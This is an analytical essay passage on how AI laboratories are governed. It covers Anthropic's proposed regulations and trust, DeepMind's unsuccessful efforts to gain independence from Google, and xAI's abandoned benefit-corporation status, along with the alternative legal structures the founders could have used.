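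Anthropic has started a voluntary waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days and exempts safety work. If a company finished a new frontier model every 120 days, that wait would take up about 12% of each cycle, while the proposed legal minimum of 60 days would take up half.

Amodei also wants to stop exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. He argues that a larger American lead would give companies room to be careful. This fits Anthropic's scaling policy, since a company that will slow down only when it is ahead needs its lead to last. However, export controls could convince China that it must race harder.

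Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had not explained how to keep regulators in check. He also argued that large laboratories would write the rules to exclude smaller ones. The proposals only partly answer these objections. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies would remain liable for the harm they cause even if they followed the rules, so no single regulator could excuse a company from every consequence. But repeated testing and long waits would still be more expensive for smaller companies than for Anthropic.

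### What binds Anthropic

Most of what Anthropic did in 2026 depends on its leaders continuing to want it.

| Commitment | Legal force | Who can change or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The public benefit | Directors must balance it against other interests | The board and stockholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the general vote |
| The Trust's power to elect directors | Rights attached to Class T stock | Founders and employees acting together, on thezvi's reading |
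| The pause in the scaling policy | Mainly Anthropic's own policy | The board |
| The six-week delay and 14-day wait | None in themselves | Anthropic's management and board |
| The five proposed rules | None until Congress passes them | Congress and the president |

President Donald Trump is the main obstacle to the proposed rules. He has argued for lighter ones, warning that strict regulation would slow American progress and that China could catch up. Amodei doesn't expect governments to move quickly. In June, he compared them in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a full day to say hello.

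Without waiting for Congress, Anthropic could make some of its own measures harder to abandon. It could write the 14-day wait into its safety framework under California's SB 53, so that breaking the rule would violate state law. It could also require the trustees' approval to shorten the wait or weaken the scaling policy. That would give the Trust a direct say over safety, which electing directors does not.

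## DeepMind's failed bid for independence and xAI's dropped benefit status

A charity can replace OpenAI's directors, and a trust can replace most of Anthropic's. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Elon Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, similar to a Delaware PBC, but xAI quietly dropped that status 14 months later.

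### The ethics board that Google agreed to

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. When Google bought the company in January 2014, it reportedly agreed to create an ethics board as a condition of the sale, according to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*. Facebook had apparently wanted DeepMind too, so the founders had leverage to ask for terms.

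Three years later, the Guardian article *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* found that the companies had disclosed almost nothing about the board. DeepMind would not say who sat on it or what it discussed. The newspaper had asked repeatedly and received one answer on the record, when Hassabis said in January 2016, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well" (quoted in *Deep Mind*, 2018, a blog's copy of the article).

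The board may have had considerable power on paper. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's 1843 magazine, that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Senior London barristers drafted it. According to a person familiar with the deal, the agreement gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it, and prevented Google from unilaterally taking over the laboratory's intellectual property. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, so the reported terms rest on anonymous sources.

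Even if those terms are accurate, the agreement had two weaknesses. The board would control AGI only after somebody decided that DeepMind had built it, and Microsoft and OpenAI had the same difficulty with their contract. Until that decision, Google could use DeepMind's less advanced technology without the board's consent, unless other terms prevented it.

After the sale, Google also owned DeepMind, the other party to the agreement. As sole shareholder, it could replace DeepMind's directors with people who would agree to change the terms or decline to enforce them. English law partly addresses this problem by allowing a contract to give a named outsider the right to enforce a term. Once the outsider has accepted or relied on that right, the parties normally need the outsider's consent to change it. An independent board with such a right would have been much harder to ignore than one made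 up of founders who worked for a Google subsidiary.

### The loss of DeepMind Health

Suleyman launched DeepMind's health division in February 2016 to build Streams, a program that would warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened. He set up an Independent Review Panel and wrote that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services".

In November 2018 Google said it had created its own health division, and five days later news emerged that the division was absorbing DeepMind Health. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. It told Hodson that no contracts had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospitals' consent. The hospitals could refuse to transfer their contracts because they were separate organisations that had signed agreements, but the panel could not stop the reorganisation.

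One panel member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017, worried that the panel was window-dressing. People familiar with the episode said he asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors and that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, thought its members' freedom to speak openly made it more radical than Bracken had expected. Speaking openly can embarrass a company into behaving better, but the panel could not stop Google from absorbing the division.

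### The talks on a separate structure

DeepMind's managers wanted a more permanent arrangement for the whole laboratory. According to a Wall Street Journal report of May 2021, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), they negotiated with Google for years. The founders argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Among other ideas, they sought a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They also proposed a partial spin-out, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*

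British nonprofits are often companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders. If DeepMind had taken that form, and Google had not controlled its membership, Google would have become a funder with a contract instead of an owner. In a partial spin-out, Google could have kept some shares while other investors or independent directors gained a say. Either way, Google would have had to give up control it had already paid for.

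In late April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. He said an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

| Arrangement | Google's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board, 2014 | Agreed | Hassabis said it had convened, but DeepMind would not name its members |
| The board's control of AGI | Agreed, according to Hodson's source | DeepMind refused to discuss the terms |
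| A nonprofit-style structure | DeepMind proposed it | Google ended the talks in 2021 |
| A partial spin-out | DeepMind proposed it | Google ended the talks in 2021 |
| Review mostly by Google executives | Google's arrangement after the talks | Hassabis announced it to staff in 2021 |

Neither company appears to have said whether the 2014 agreement remained in force. A board of Google executives might still reject a dangerous project, but its members would be poorly placed to resist Google itself.

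DeepMind is a wholly owned subsidiary of Google, so it has only the independence Google grants it. Google appoints its directors, pays for its research and can reorganise it. DeepMind's leaders would need Google's permission to stop competing with a careful rival and lend it researchers. The directors of Google's parent, Alphabet, owe their duties to Alphabet and its stockholders.

DeepMind had more freedom in practice than this suggests. Hodson found that by 2019 Google had interfered little outside the health division. Many employees felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, and Google preferred to keep them in a semi-independent laboratory rather than lose them to Facebook or Apple. But this protection depended on Hassabis personally and on how badly Google needed his staff.

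In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group, as Fortune (2023) reported. This gave him more influence over Google's AI work but made DeepMind harder to separate from the rest of the company.

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, replaced him, according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026). Employees described a bitter internal dispute over defence contracts, of the kind an independent board could have settled. Kavukcuoglu said that DeepMind's mission "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity does not change", and stressed the need for "velocity" (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)).

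Several engineers fear that the firewall between DeepMind and Google is breaking down without Hassabis in charge, according to Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026). Google disputes this and says the lab keeps its research autonomy. Outsiders have little way to check, because there is no published agreement to judge Google's conduct against.

### xAI's 14 months as a benefit corporation

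X.AI Corp. was formed in Nevada on March 9, 2023, according to the *Filing History* (2023) on SilverFlume, the state's business portal. As a benefit corporation, it had to pursue "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that Nevada law also required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report on its public impact. Both requirements went further than Delaware's.

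The stated benefit did not mention AI or safety. A company could plausibly claim a positive impact by offering a useful chatbot at a low price, even if it did little to test the chatbot for dangerous abilities.

Only a director or large shareholder could sue to enforce the benefit, according to *Elon Musk's xAI jumps on the bandwagon of rich startups benefiting humanity*. This offers little protection when one person controls the company. He can choose most of the directors, and the other large shareholders have usually invested because they trust him.

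xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024, according to Nevada records that CNBC reported and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI over its own mission, in an earlier case than the one he lost in 2026. The change went largely unnoticed for at least a year. In May 2025 Fortune (2025) still listed xAI, along with Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation. CNBC's report came later that year.

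Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI makes xAI's dropped benefit status embarrassing for him, but the two companies were in different legal positions. OpenAI had accepted charitable donations, including Musk's, whereas xAI was for-profit from the start, so dropping its benefit status did not divert a donor's gift.

xAI does not appear to have explained its decision publicly. It may have wanted to avoid the yearly assessment or to have more freedom to merge with Musk's other companies, though nothing public confirms either motive. A need for capital is a less convincing explanation. xAI disclosed plans to raise at least $1 billion while it was still a benefit corporation, and Anthropic has raised much more without giving up its own status.

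Musk combined xAI with his social media company, X, in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired the combined business in February 2026. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, its directors would have had to consider the public benefit when approving these deals. Since the second deal, xAI, much like DeepMind, has had a parent that can decide how much independence to allow it.

State-required disclosure doesn't depend on an owner's continuing consent, but a company can challenge the requirement in court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) is an amicus brief in a Ninth Circuit case over California's generative AI transparency law. If the law survives, Musk cannot avoid it by amending xAI's articles.

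### What the founders could have secured

DeepMind's best opportunity to secure its independence came before the sale, while it had another interested buyer and Google did not yet control its board. It could have issued one special share to an independent trust, with the right to appoint most of the directors and veto any transfer of its most powerful technology. English company law generally protects the rights attached to a class of shares from changes that its holders haven't approved, so Google could have bought every other share without being able to remove the trust's rights.

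Google would probably have paid less for DeepMind if a trust could have withheld some of its technology. Suppose half of the $600 million price Hodson reports was for that technology, and Google saw a one-in-five chance that the trust would withhold it. The expected loss would be $60 million, so Google might have offered $540 million.

Paying for research afterwards would have been a much larger problem. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million. Five years of such losses would have come to about £1.4 billion, three and a half times the £400 million purchase price reported by the Guardian. A trust with a veto but no money could have stopped Google from using the technology, but Google could then have stopped paying the researchers. To be secure, DeepMind would have needed a long-term funding contract or an endowment as well as the special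 share.

DeepMind could also have remained independent. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games. But without Alphabet's money, DeepMind would have needed as much as £336 million from games or new investors in 2017 to run a research programme of the same size. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, reports that Hassabis understood the importance of capital when he sold the company. Both accounts can be true, since DeepMind could have had enough money in 2014 and still expected to run short later.

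DeepMind's early investors might have accepted a cap on their returns more readily than a restriction on selling the company. They made about 51 times their money (a 5,000% return) when Google bought DeepMind, well below the 100-fold cap that OpenAI later offered its first investors. But that return depended on a sale, so a trust that could have blocked one might have deterred them in 2010, when few people wanted to finance a company whose aim was AGI.

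xAI could have protected its status more cheaply by requiring a very large vote to end it. If a founder holds 55% of the votes and a majority is enough, as in Delaware, he can drop the status alone. He needs about a quarter of the other votes under a two-thirds rule, and 78% of them under a 90% rule. Even a 90% rule would fail if he chose investors who always voted with him, so a veto for an independent trust would be stronger.

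Anthropic's experience suggests that a trust would not have prevented xAI from raising capital, although Anthropic's investors may have tolerated one because the business was growing so fast. The main drawback would have been for Musk, who would have had to give up some control and had already fallen out with OpenAI's other founders over who would control their company. A rule requiring 60 days' public notice before xAI could drop its benefit status would have been a very small burden on him. It would not have stopped him from dropping the status, but investors, employees and customers would have known about the change before it took effect.
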